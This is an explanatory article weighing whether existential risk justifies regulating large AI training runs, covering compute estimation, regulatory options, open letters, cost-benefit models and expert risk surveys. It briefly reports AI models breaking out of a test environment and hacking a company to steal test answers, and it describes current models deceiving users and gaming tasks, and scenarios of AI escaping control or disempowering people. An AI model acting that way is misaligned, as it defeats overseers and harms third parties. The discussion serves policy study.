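# Does existential risk justify regulating large AI training runs?

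## What is a large training run, and what would regulating it involve?

A training run is the computation that sets an AI model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and few companies can pay for them. Since 2023, a growing number of researchers, campaigners and company leaders have argued that governments should control these runs because the resulting models could one day kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. Their proposals range from requiring developers to tell a regulator about a run to banning such runs outright. Critics answer that nobody can estimate the danger well enough to legislate on it, that the size of a run is a poor guide to what the model can do, or that the rules would do too much harm to research, open software, competition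 and privacy.

### Pre-training, post-training and inference

Developers train the language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers track progress with a number called the loss, which falls as the predictions improve.

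After pre-training, a model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers show it examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

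Running the finished model to get outputs is called inference. One answer takes very little computation compared with the training run, but a popular model handles so many requests that companies need large data centres for inference too. Heavy chip use at a data centre therefore does not prove that a company is training a model there.

### Measuring a run

The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP: single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. For a language model there is a simple estimate:

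training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), whose first author was the same Jared Kaplan. To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. The algorithm then works backwards through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. The estimate leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, but this is a small share of the total for models of the shape the paper covers.

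DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a good worked example because its developers published the figures. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. It is a "mixture of experts": the network contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Idle sub-networks do no arithmetic, so the right figure for the formula is the active count, a correction that *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a paper on the carbon emissions of training, also applies. DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

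6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Someone who mistakenly used all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would estimate 6 × 10^25 FLOP, 18 times the correct figure. That error would put the model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which European Union law imposes heavier duties.

A regulator can also estimate the number of operations from the hardware. DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. Pre-training took just under two months, and the whole run used 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Dividing the operations by the chip-hours gives about 3.3 × 10^14 useful operations per chip per second, a third of the peak speed that the research institute Epoch AI uses to convert FLOP into dollars.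 That fraction is plausible for a real run, so the two methods support each other. The European Commission (2025) provides for both methods in its guidelines to the EU's AI Act, where it calls them the "architecture-based" and "hardware-based" approaches.

The formula also works for comparing models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has fewer total parameters than DeepSeek-V3, but it uses all 405 billion on every token. By the formula, training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, eleven times DeepSeek-V3's figure. The software developer Simon Willison noted that it also took eleven times the chip-hours.

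Computation for reinforcement learning has to be counted separately from pre-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a method in which the model generates a group of answers to each prompt, a reference copy evaluates them, and the algorithm then updates the parameters. The first two steps each take two operations per parameter for each generated token and the update takes six, so a token takes about ten, compared with six in pre-training. Leaving out post-training would hardly change the total for DeepSeek-V3, which used only about 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours on it. A rule that counted only pre-training would miss much more at a company that does a lot of post-training.

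DeepSeek-V3 was cheap for its time and is small by 2026 standards. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run Epoch knows of produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 150 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. At DeepSeek's efficiency and hardware rental price, such a run would cost roughly $850 million. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* similarly puts the most expensive run to date in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

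The largest data centre Epoch lists, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion and has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips (700,000 "H100-equivalents"). If all of it could work on one job at DeepSeek's efficiency, it would repeat the DeepSeek-V3 run in four hours. Some leading models don't need a record-sized run. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP.

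### Existential and catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of existential risk in 2002: a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half matters for AI because people could survive in large numbers and still lose that potential, for instance if AI systems gained power that no human institution could ever take back.

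The word "permanently" means that the definition excludes a war that killed a billion people and set civilisation back two centuries, if the survivors' descendants recovered. The risk of very large harms that humanity would survive is usually called catastrophic risk. Legislators find catastrophic risk easier to handle because they can define it by a number of deaths or an amount of damage.

Existential risks and lesser catastrophic risks support regulation in different ways. Someone who thinks AI could never cause human extinction can still want rules to prevent a cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals. After such an attack, lawmakers could study what went wrong and tighten the rules, but an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to try again. Advocates of strict limits base much of their case on this, though it also means they are arguing from an event that has never happened.

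### Five degrees of regulation

Most proposals fall somewhere on a scale of five degrees, here in rising order.

| Degree | What the developer must do | When the run may go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Tell the government about the run and its size | Always |
| Mandatory testing | Check the model for dangerous abilities and deal with what turns up | Normally, though bad results can hold up release or further training |
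| Licensing | Get permission in advance | Only once the regulator agrees |
| Cap | Keep the run below a ceiling | Only below the ceiling, however careful the developer |
| Prohibition | Stay out of a whole line of development | Not until lawmakers lift the ban |

Even the mildest degree of regulation would tell governments the size of commercial runs, which they often do not know and outsiders mostly guess at. Epoch AI could estimate Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP only by working back from its benchmark scores, and marked the result as low-precision. In the EU, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model passes 10^25 FLOP or they expect it to, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Reports can cover more than size. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's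 AI research AI systems now perform, how well its staff oversee AI agents, and where its computing power goes.

Testing rules also require developers to look for dangers in their models. Developers of the most advanced models on the EU market, for example, must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the European Commission says include loss of control over the model. Licensing goes further by requiring developers to get permission before they start a run, whereas under less strict rules they can go ahead unless the regulator has a reason to stop them.

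A cap removes judgement about individual training runs. It can use measures other than FLOP, and companies can adopt one without a law. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt "common limits" based on pre-training loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. Successive limits like these are one form of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. A government could also write the same limits into law.

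Prohibition usually targets a kind of system, such as "superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. No inspector can tell from a half-finished run whether it will produce superintelligence, so a ban would probably need a size cap or a licensing requirement to work. A state could also combine the degrees of regulation, asking for reports on runs above one size, requiring licences above a second and forbidding all runs above a third.

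### Four sides of scope

How burdensome a rule is depends on its scope as well as its strictness. Scope means the models, people, activities and territory the rule covers. A ban that affects three companies may disturb ordinary life less than a reporting duty on everyone who owns a fast graphics card.

Lawmakers would have to decide both where to set the compute threshold and whom to regulate, as DeepSeek-V3 illustrates. DeepSeek trained it with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is well above the 10^23 at which the Commission counts a model that generates language as "general-purpose", but below the 10^25 that brings heavier duties. The rules that apply to it therefore depend on where the threshold is set. Because it is an open-weight model, anyone is free to download, run and modify it. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to regulate only the original developer or also people who retrain the model,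 cloud companies that rent out the chips, and perhaps the chips' owners.

A rule might cover pre-training alone, or also post-training, experiments that no customer sees, the publication of training methods, and inference. These activities are hard to separate: reinforcement learning, for example, already includes a good deal of inference, since the model has to produce the answers it is scored on. A rule also needs a territorial scope. A Chinese company built DeepSeek-V3, and people all over the world run it. A government might claim authority over chips on its soil, companies based there, or any model offered to its residents, and each choice would leave different cases uncovered.

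### How the idea spread

The demand reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no general pause followed. The institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in for the system's power, which is the reasoning behind a compute threshold. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, perhaps because it asked for no particular rule. The next big statement, from the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, called for a prohibition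 on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) counted more than 800 signers at its release, and the Center for AI Safety later counted over 50,000.

By July 2026, employees of the AI companies were making a more cautious version of the request. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Alina Maria Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reported that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July, and Willison (2026) found 1,324 names on it a few days later. The letter asked the US government to support an international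 effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In Beatrice Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), experts said that no single company can credibly slow down alone without losing ground to less careful rivals. Anthropic's chief executive signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, though a tally in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* put the signers at about 10% of Anthropic's staff and 3% of OpenAI's. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, complained that the signers had played down the danger, and said that engineers who disagreed that badly about a bridge would close it at once. In September, the legislators who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws called on the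 companies to cooperate on pacing themselves, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).

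## How does the argument from existential risk to regulation work?

The case for restricting large training runs on grounds of existential risk rests on five premises:

1. Training AI systems much more capable than today's carries a real chance of human extinction or of permanent loss of control to AI.
2. Nobody could undo that harm, so governments cannot wait for an accident and then fix the rules, or leave the matter to lawsuits.
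3. The danger falls on everyone, while each developer gains by racing ahead.
4. Such systems take very large training runs, which only a few organisations can carry out and which governments could find and stop.
5. Restricting those runs lowers the risk by enough to justify the cost.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend strong versions of all five in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

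Their case for the danger starts from the fact that an automated process, not an engineer, sets a model's parameters. Nobody can tell from the parameters why the model made a particular choice or what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. Developers therefore cannot simply install the goals they want, a difficulty researchers call the alignment problem. Current models sometimes deceive users or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts, and Scher and colleagues expect alignment to get harder as systems become more capable. A powerful enough system might disempower people on purpose, for instance to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing another goal. The misbehaviour of current models is good evidence that developers do not fully control what they train, but weaker evidence of a future takeover, which would also require much greater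 abilities and a goal that the system kept for a long time.

Irreversibility also explains why the argument concerns training as well as sales. If a system could escape control while its developer was still training or testing it, a rule that applied only on release would come too late.

The premise about racing is familiar in economics. A company's 5,000 employees are less than a millionth of the people it would put at risk, but the company would keep a large part of the profit. Scher and colleagues add that even developers who worry about catastrophe may see no point in stopping alone. Elon Musk, for example, has indicated that he takes part because the race would go on without him. The same logic applies to governments. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause, and that a deal between the two countries without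 global enforcement would add a delay of perhaps a couple of years. If they are right, the argument for a strict national law is much weaker than for a strict international one.

Large training runs look like a good target for regulation because the chips they need come from a concentrated supply chain. Better training methods could make smaller runs dangerous and so weaken this reasoning, which is why the treaty would also restrict some research. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan has drawbacks. It would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information, and create some routes to authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they think continuing the AI race would be worse.

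### What each degree of regulation requires

Someone can reject the treaty and still accept a good deal of regulation, because the milder rules rest on weaker claims.

| Degree | How dangerous must large runs be? | What else must be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Possibly dangerous | The size of a run tells officials something useful |
| Mandatory testing | Dangerous often enough to repay the cost of checking | Tests can find the danger in time, and some developers would skip them |
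| Licensing | Dangerous enough that one wrong decision could be intolerable | A regulator can tell an acceptable run from an unacceptable one |
| Cap | Dangerous above a certain size, even with a careful developer | Danger rises with size, and the benefits of larger runs can wait |
| Prohibition | Very dangerous, with no known way to make them safe | Nearly every country takes part, and people use the time to make AI safer |

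Hardly any of the argument is needed to justify a reporting requirement. A government might want to know about large training runs because of cyberattacks or unemployment, and it could repeal the requirement with little loss if the reports turned out to be useless. The case for testing doesn't depend on irreversible harm either, since the risk of a catastrophe humanity could recover from is reason enough to check a model before it is sold.

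The case for licensing depends more on the regulator's competence than on the size of the risk. Scher and colleagues reject licensing because nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI, so the licensing office would have no sound test to apply. A supporter of licensing can reply that an office without a sound test should refuse all licences, which would amount to a ban until such a test exists. The case for an outright ban requires all five premises to hold in a strong form. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could still oppose a ban because they think it would not lower the risk, or would not lower it enough to outweigh the ban's drawbacks.

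### What one percentage point is worth

About 8.2 billion people are alive. Lowering the probability of human extinction by one percentage point therefore saves, in expectation:

0.01 × 8.2 billion = 82 million lives

"In expectation" means on average over many such gambles, though in any one of them either everyone dies or nobody does. Nick Bostrom, in a paper discussed below, cites a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. One percentage point of extinction risk therefore equals, in expectation, about sixteen months of deaths from all causes.

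The condition for restricting training follows directly. Restriction is worthwhile if

fall in risk × loss from the catastrophe > cost of restriction

with both sides in the same units, whether lives, years of life or money. Much of the public debate is about the size of the risk, but what counts here is how far the restriction lowers it. A law that brought a 10% risk down to 9.9% would gain a tenth of a percentage point, or 8.2 million expected lives. If the law merely moved the work to less careful developers, the fall could be negative. A temporary restriction also gains little unless something improves in the meantime, because otherwise developers take the same gamble later.

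Counting lives accounts for extinction, but not for a permanent loss of control that leaves most people alive. In that case people would lose freedom, welfare and future prospects, and there is no agreed way to quantify those losses. Leaving them out makes the case for restriction look weaker than its supporters believe it is.

### Would other industries accept a 10% risk?

Scher and colleagues argue that tolerating a 10% risk of extinction would be inconsistent with how societies treat other dangers. They take the figure from surveys and public statements by researchers. They argue that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

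Published safety targets provide a way to check this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that British nuclear limits class the risk of death to a member of the public as "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. If the 10% extinction risk were spread evenly over ten years, each person would face a risk of about 1 in 100 per year, which is 100 times the upper limit and 10,000 times the lower one. Spread over a century, the risk would still be ten times the upper limit. The ten-year risk would have to be below about 0.1% to meet that limit. The comparison therefore holds if the 10% estimate is roughly right.

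It supports something weaker than a ban, though. A nuclear plant that meets the British limits may operate. Similar limits for AI would require developers to show that a training run was safe enough. Nuclear engineers can also estimate their risks far better than AI developers can. Koessler and colleagues call estimates of AI risk highly unreliable and advise against using a numerical limit as the sole basis for a strict rule. They recommend that companies and regulators use such limits mainly to help decide which abilities in a model should trigger extra precautions.

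Nuclear power and advanced AI also differ in what people get in return for the risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that anyone setting a risk limit has to weigh harms against benefits and decide how much the cost of precautions should count. A country that refuses a nuclear plant can make electricity some other way, but if advanced AI could cure diseases that nothing else will cure in time, a higher limit might be reasonable. The nuclear comparison shows that a 10% risk would be extraordinary by existing standards, but it doesn't show whether the benefits could justify that risk.

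### Putting a price on the risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, approaches the trade-off with tools that governments already use. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million per life that US agencies use to judge safety measures. The figure comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their own chance of dying. For a 1% chance of death, it gives:

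1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

US GDP per person is about $85,000, so removing the risk would be worth more than a year's average income. Jones suggests spreading the sum over the one or two decades before the danger arrives, which makes it 5–10% of income a year. He cites Covid-19 as a precedent. He estimates that it killed about 0.3% of those at risk, and fighting it cost Americans nearly 4% of GDP in lost activity.

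The same step gives a break-even point for any rule. A reporting duty that cost each American one dollar would break even if it lowered everyone's risk of death by one in ten million. A cap that cost 1% of income a year for twenty years would come to $17,000 per person, and would have to lower that risk by 0.17 percentage points to break even. A small chance of catastrophe can therefore justify a reporting duty without justifying a cap.

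The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk for certain. Real spending might achieve much less, so Jones builds a model in which people divide their income between consumption and safety. In the basic case, a 1% extinction risk arrives once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. People value only their own lives, not those of future generations. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Because nobody knows the right inputs, he also ran 10 million simulations with different ones, drawing the starting risk from between zero and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the simulations, typically those with a low risk or ineffective spending.

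These shares look much too high, even on the model's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. This lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones values a life in years of consumption, but the model compares that value with ten years of income as if they were one year. With matching units, the best share to spend is 15.8% if the starting risk is 10%, and zero if it is 1%. The simulations have the same problem.

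Jones's method still works after this correction, and it still supports very large spending if the risk is near the 10% that Scher and colleagues cite. If the risk is 1%, the case for such spending depends on finding measures more than twice as effective as the ones he assumes. Such measures may well exist. Jones guesses that spending a whole year of GDP would remove only a quarter of the total risk, which is pessimistic if a few well-chosen rules could remove as much. But his model can't show that limits on training would be that effective.

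### How much risk is growth worth?

If AI would have made people much richer or healthier, limits on training could cause a loss far larger than any safety budget. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a one-off risk of extinction society should accept for those benefits. In his main comparison, he assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite. He includes the second, extreme case to see how much risk wealth alone could ever justify.

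The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. When γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a limit as consumption grows. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking in each case.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
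|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones prefers the lower two rows, partly because γ = 1 implies that people would accept almost any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, an implication he finds unappealing. In those two rows, growth alone would not justify a 10% risk, even if it made people infinitely wealthy, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more consumption and have a lot of life to lose.

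The acceptable risk at γ = 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29% if AI also halved the death rate, which in the model raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does, and they directly offset the chance of an early death. An opponent of restriction who accepts a 10% risk therefore has to rely mainly on AI's medical benefits.

Small changes in the risk also change the best choice. In a simpler version of the model with γ = 1, an AI with a 1% extinction risk per year is worth using for 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction over that period. At 2% per year, the best choice is to shut it down immediately. Jones calls both rates "completely made up" and says that the paper isn't meant to settle whether to stop AI.

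Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, which would lower every figure in the table. His main model includes only a choice between using AI and never using it, though he notes that waiting could be better if safety work lowers the risk. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of a pause, and a 2025 correction to the code showed that a pause is the best choice in some cases.

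### The lives lost while waiting

Nick Bostrom, who gave existential risk its standard definition, has made the most detailed case that delay is itself deadly. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. The operation could kill the patient, but so will the disease. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives people longer lives on average when

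(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Most proposals for restriction would delay superintelligence rather than rule it out forever, so Bostrom's results on timing matter more. He supposes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year and looks for the best date to launch. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50%. If the risk starts at 5%, it is best to launch at once. Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety research makes steady progress.

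The break-even condition explains these numbers. With a starting risk of 20%, one year of research at that pace removes two percentage points, which saves 164 million expected lives. Waiting also loses expected lives, equal to the number of people who die during the year times the 80% chance that an immediate launch would have saved them. To give everyone 40 years on average, Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, or 205 million people. Eighty per cent of 205 million is also 164 million. The expected gain and loss are almost equal, so there is little reason to wait.

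But only about 62 million people die each year. Bostrom's model gives everyone the same chance of dying in any year, whereas most people now alive have decades left to live. At the actual death rate, a year's delay loses about 50 million expected lives and saves 164 million. Putting that rate into his formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to roughly a decade, even if superintelligence would end nearly all disease and ageing immediately. If the cures arrived slowly or reached only some people, a delay would lose even fewer lives.

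Slow safety research can reverse this conclusion. If a year of research lowered the same 20% risk only to 19.8%, a year's delay would save about 16 million expected lives but lose 50 million. A supporter of restriction therefore has to show that AI is dangerous now and that the extra time would make it sufficiently safer.

Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters more than its length. In his view, researchers could learn fastest once they could study the dangerous system itself, so he would move quickly until that point and then perhaps pause before full deployment. This fits a licence for the final stages better than an immediate cap on all large runs. Scher and colleagues worry that waiting would make a later halt harder to enforce, because chips may spread and AI may start to speed up its own development. One of their main disagreements with Bostrom is therefore whether a late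 pause is possible at all.

People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose if it goes wrong, so Bostrom argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst-off should favour shorter delays. He does not claim that his models are enough to decide policy, because real pauses can backfire in ways he did not model.

### Future generations and tiny probabilities

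Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only people who are already alive. His earlier argument for reducing existential risk rested mainly on people who might live in the future. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes the calculation that Bostrom made in 2013. If a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for another billion years, there would be about 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save:

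10^−8 × 10^16 = 100 million lives

The same change would save 82 lives among people alive today. If future people count this much, almost any measure that might slightly reduce the risk seems worth taking.

This conclusion is open to the charge of fanaticism, the objection that a decision rule shouldn't let a minute chance of an enormous gain outweigh every ordinary good. A government that followed the rule could neglect hospitals and schools for a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of such a gain. The charge is serious against the 2013 calculation but much weaker against the argument about present lives, because a fall in risk of one percentage point isn't minute, and people routinely insure themselves against less likely events. Supporters of an individual law should still be careful, because it might change the risk by far less than that. In that case they can defend the law by showing that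 it costs little.

David Thorstad, a philosopher, sets the fanaticism charge aside and attacks the size of the gain. In Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, the simplest model gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

At an existential risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, compared with nearly a thousand at 0.1%. Anyone who expects the risk to stay high must also expect humanity to die out fairly soon, which leaves less future to save.

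Suppose people halve the risk in this century alone. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival much more than halving a 2% risk, but the expected future after that is shorter because later centuries are riskier. The two effects cancel exactly, so the gain is half of v in both cases. Even removing this century's risk would be worth no more than one additional century. If later centuries are better, the gain grows, but it is still smaller when the risk is high. With linear growth in value, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century at a 20% risk per century, and 50 centuries at 0.2%.

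*Three mistakes* adds that Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk isn't tiny in practice. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to bring its risk below two in a million per century and keep it there. Thorstad contrasts this with the 15–20% that several well-known writers estimate for this century. Reducing one danger also achieves less when others remain. A published estimate of the value of preventing biological catastrophes put the cost, in its most favourable model, at between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. Thorstad recalculates this with a total risk of 20% per century and gets between $50 and $200. Restrictions on AI would also achieve less if other risks remained, because people who survive AI could still die in a pandemic or a nuclear war.

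The main way to restore the enormous value of reducing existential risk is to suppose that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will soon become very low. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) finds the evidence for this weak and suggests that only arguments involving AI could be strong enough, for instance that a safe superintelligence would protect people from everything else. This argument is a problem for supporters of a long ban, because the ban would postpone that protection.

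Giving future people more weight doesn't always favour caution, either. When Jones reduced the discount on the future almost to zero in *The A.I. Dilemma*, and let AI halve the death rate, the acceptable risk rose above 90%. Refusing AI forever would deny longer lives to people in every later generation, and those losses add up to an enormous total. But the result depends on the refusal being permanent, since a ten-year delay would preserve nearly all of those benefits.

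Advocates of regulation can avoid most of these disputes by basing their argument on the interests of people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They also think cost-benefit analysis is a better guide for a democracy, because the argument from future generations would demand extreme sacrifices from present ones. Thorstad's criticisms barely affect this version. He denies that reducing the risk is worth billions of centuries, but the value of a single century still includes the lives of everyone now alive, so reducing the risk by one percentage point would still save 82 million lives in expectation.

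Leaving future people out of the argument weakens the case for delay, because they no longer outweigh the people who would die during it. If superintelligence would prevent all deaths from the day it arrived, each year of delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by up to three quarters of a percentage point to offset the deaths it allowed. Counting the people of even the next few centuries would reduce that requirement considerably, because extinction would prevent their lives and a short delay would not.

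## Are the risk estimates good enough to make law on?

The economic models of Jones and Bostrom take the risk of extinction as an input, and their conclusions depend heavily on it. Published estimates of the risk from AI range from below 0.01% to above 99%, so a lawmaker who wants to use such a model needs to know where the estimates come from and which are trustworthy.

### What AI researchers told a survey

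The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). AI Impacts, a research group, wrote to people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, and paid those who answered. 2,778 people replied, about 15% of those it reached. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

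The survey had three versions of the question about extinction, and each respondent saw only one of them.

| What is the probability of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from... | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| future AI advances? | 5% | 16.2% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI systems? | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances within the next 100 years? | 5% | 14.4% |

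The means are so much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. The median of 5% better represents a typical researcher's view. The mean is the right figure for a cost-benefit calculation that gives every respondent's opinion equal weight, and using it makes the case for regulation about three times as strong.

The median estimate for extinction through loss of control was also twice as high as the one for extinction from AI advances of every kind. The first can't be more likely than the second, because losing control is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but a group with settled views would not have produced this pattern. Mentioning loss of control probably brought a particular story to mind and made extinction seem more likely.

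The 10% figure that Scher and colleagues use in their comparison with nuclear power rests partly on another question in the same survey. Respondents had to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Scher and colleagues report that 38% of respondents put at least 10% on the worst outcome, so most put less than that on it, even while assuming that such machines would exist. On the direct questions about extinction, Grace and colleagues report that the share who gave at least 10% was as high as 51%. Many respondents were also unsure whether the outcome would be good or bad. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% still gave extremely good outcomes a chance of at least 5%.

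Wording had an even larger effect on the researchers' predictions about timing. They gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but that machines could fully take over every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a 69-year gap is hard to justify. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

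Critics disagree about which way the sample is biased. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that it may lean towards alarm, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Both could be true, since someone who expects AI to become very powerful may also expect it to be dangerous. The survey's leader replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings. With a response rate of 15%, nobody can rule out a large bias. In the worst case, every researcher who ignored the invitation would have answered below 10%, and the share at or above 10% would fall from 38% to about 6%, which is still roughly a thousand published AI researchers.

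A researcher who can build a language model may know little about how one could escape control. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would have reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The experts who knew least about such ideas tended to worry least. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them.

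Self-selected groups give much higher estimates. At a public event at Harvard, the typical audience member put the risk at around 50% before hearing the speakers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap between this and the researchers' 5% partly to who attended and partly to changes in the question. Among 59 leading figures in work on existential risk who answered a survey in February 2026, the median estimate was 25% by 2100. People who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it, so this median can't show what an impartial expert would say.

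### Experts against superforecasters

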